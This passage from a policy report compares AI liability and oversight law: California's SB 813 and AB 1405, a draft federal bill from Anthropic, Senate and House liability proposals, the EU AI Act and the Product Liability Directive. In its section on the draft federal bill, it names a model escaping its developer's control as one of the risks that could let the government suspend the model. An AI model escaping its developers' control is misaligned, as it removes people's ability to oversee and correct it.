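California's SB 813, which resembles Dean Ball's proposal to reward developers that accept private oversight, went through a similar change. An early version would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model later hurt someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. Victims could have rebutted that presumption with evidence of carelessness, which they must prove in a negligence case anyway, so it would have protected developers much less than the Illinois shield.

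The law California enacted on 9 September 2026 keeps the private evaluators, but its summary includes no such presumption. By January 2028, a state agency must begin work on choosing and overseeing "independent verification organizations" that assess the risks of AI systems. The framework is voluntary, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Without the legal protection, developers have less reason to volunteer, though an insurer or a large customer might ask for an assessment.

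A companion law covers the auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public registry that the state must set up by January 2029. After that, only registered auditors may do the audits the law covers. They can't negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company if they have an interest that would impair their independence. Neither law's summary mentions insurance or any change to who pays for harm.

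### Proposals in Congress

Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress that would create national rules for the largest developers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that these developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans, report major incidents to the Commerce Department, and undergo regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to report it.

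The government could stop a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would need an order from a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

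Like an injunction, this would let a court act before anyone was hurt. But the government would have to prove its case, whereas under a licensing system the developer has to show that its model is safe before release. The outcome would also depend on how probable a judge thought the harm had to be. A judge might not call a one-in-1,000 chance of a million deaths a foreseeable, near-term risk, even though the expected loss is 1,000 lives.

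The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. That could displace much of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 without affecting ordinary lawsuits, but *Riegel* and *Geier* show that the outcome would depend heavily on the exact wording. The bill would bind Anthropic, among other companies, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* describes the company's lobbying as quiet. In early November, the draft was one of several competing proposals.

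Other members of Congress want to strengthen liability. On 30 September 2026, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI when people misuse it (Grande, 2026, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Criminal penalties could partly solve the problem of companies that can't pay damages, because an executive can go to prison even if the company is bankrupt.

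A week later, a House Democrat released draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, as Grande (2026) reported in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Such a law would make suits more likely to succeed but wouldn't increase developers' assets, so it would help most with harms that developers can afford to pay for.

### The European Union

The EU has separate laws for regulation and liability. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

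Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 500 times the highest penalty for a single violation in Illinois.

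In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims sue. If a victim showed that a company had broken certain safety duties, a court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. The company could have tried to disprove that link. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

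Victims can instead seek compensation under the EU's Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defects even if they weren't careless. A court must presume a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, so a breach of regulation can help a victim much as negligence per se does in the United States. A criminal's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect contributed to the harm. The families of people killed with an AI-designed weapon would still have to show that the model's weak safeguards made it defective.

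The directive has other limits. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as those from a market crash. Manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although member states may remove this defence. It could matter a great deal for AI, because even developers don't fully understand how their models behave. Obeying the law is a defence only if the legal requirements caused the defect.

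### Insurance and near-miss damages

None of these American or European laws requires a frontier developer to insure against a catastrophe, post a bond, or pay damages for a near miss. Price-Anderson and the Texas drilling law do require insurance or bonds in their industries. Weil has worked with lawmakers in New York and Rhode Island on bills that would increase developers' liability, according to Munis.

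In October 2020, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose strict liability for high-risk AI systems and to require their operators to insure against it. Parliament also wanted to cap compensation for deaths and injuries at €2 million per accident. If 100 people died, their families would have received €20,000 each. The Commission left strict liability and compulsory insurance out of its 2022 proposal, but promised to reconsider them five years after the directive took effect. It later withdrew the directive, which ended that commitment.
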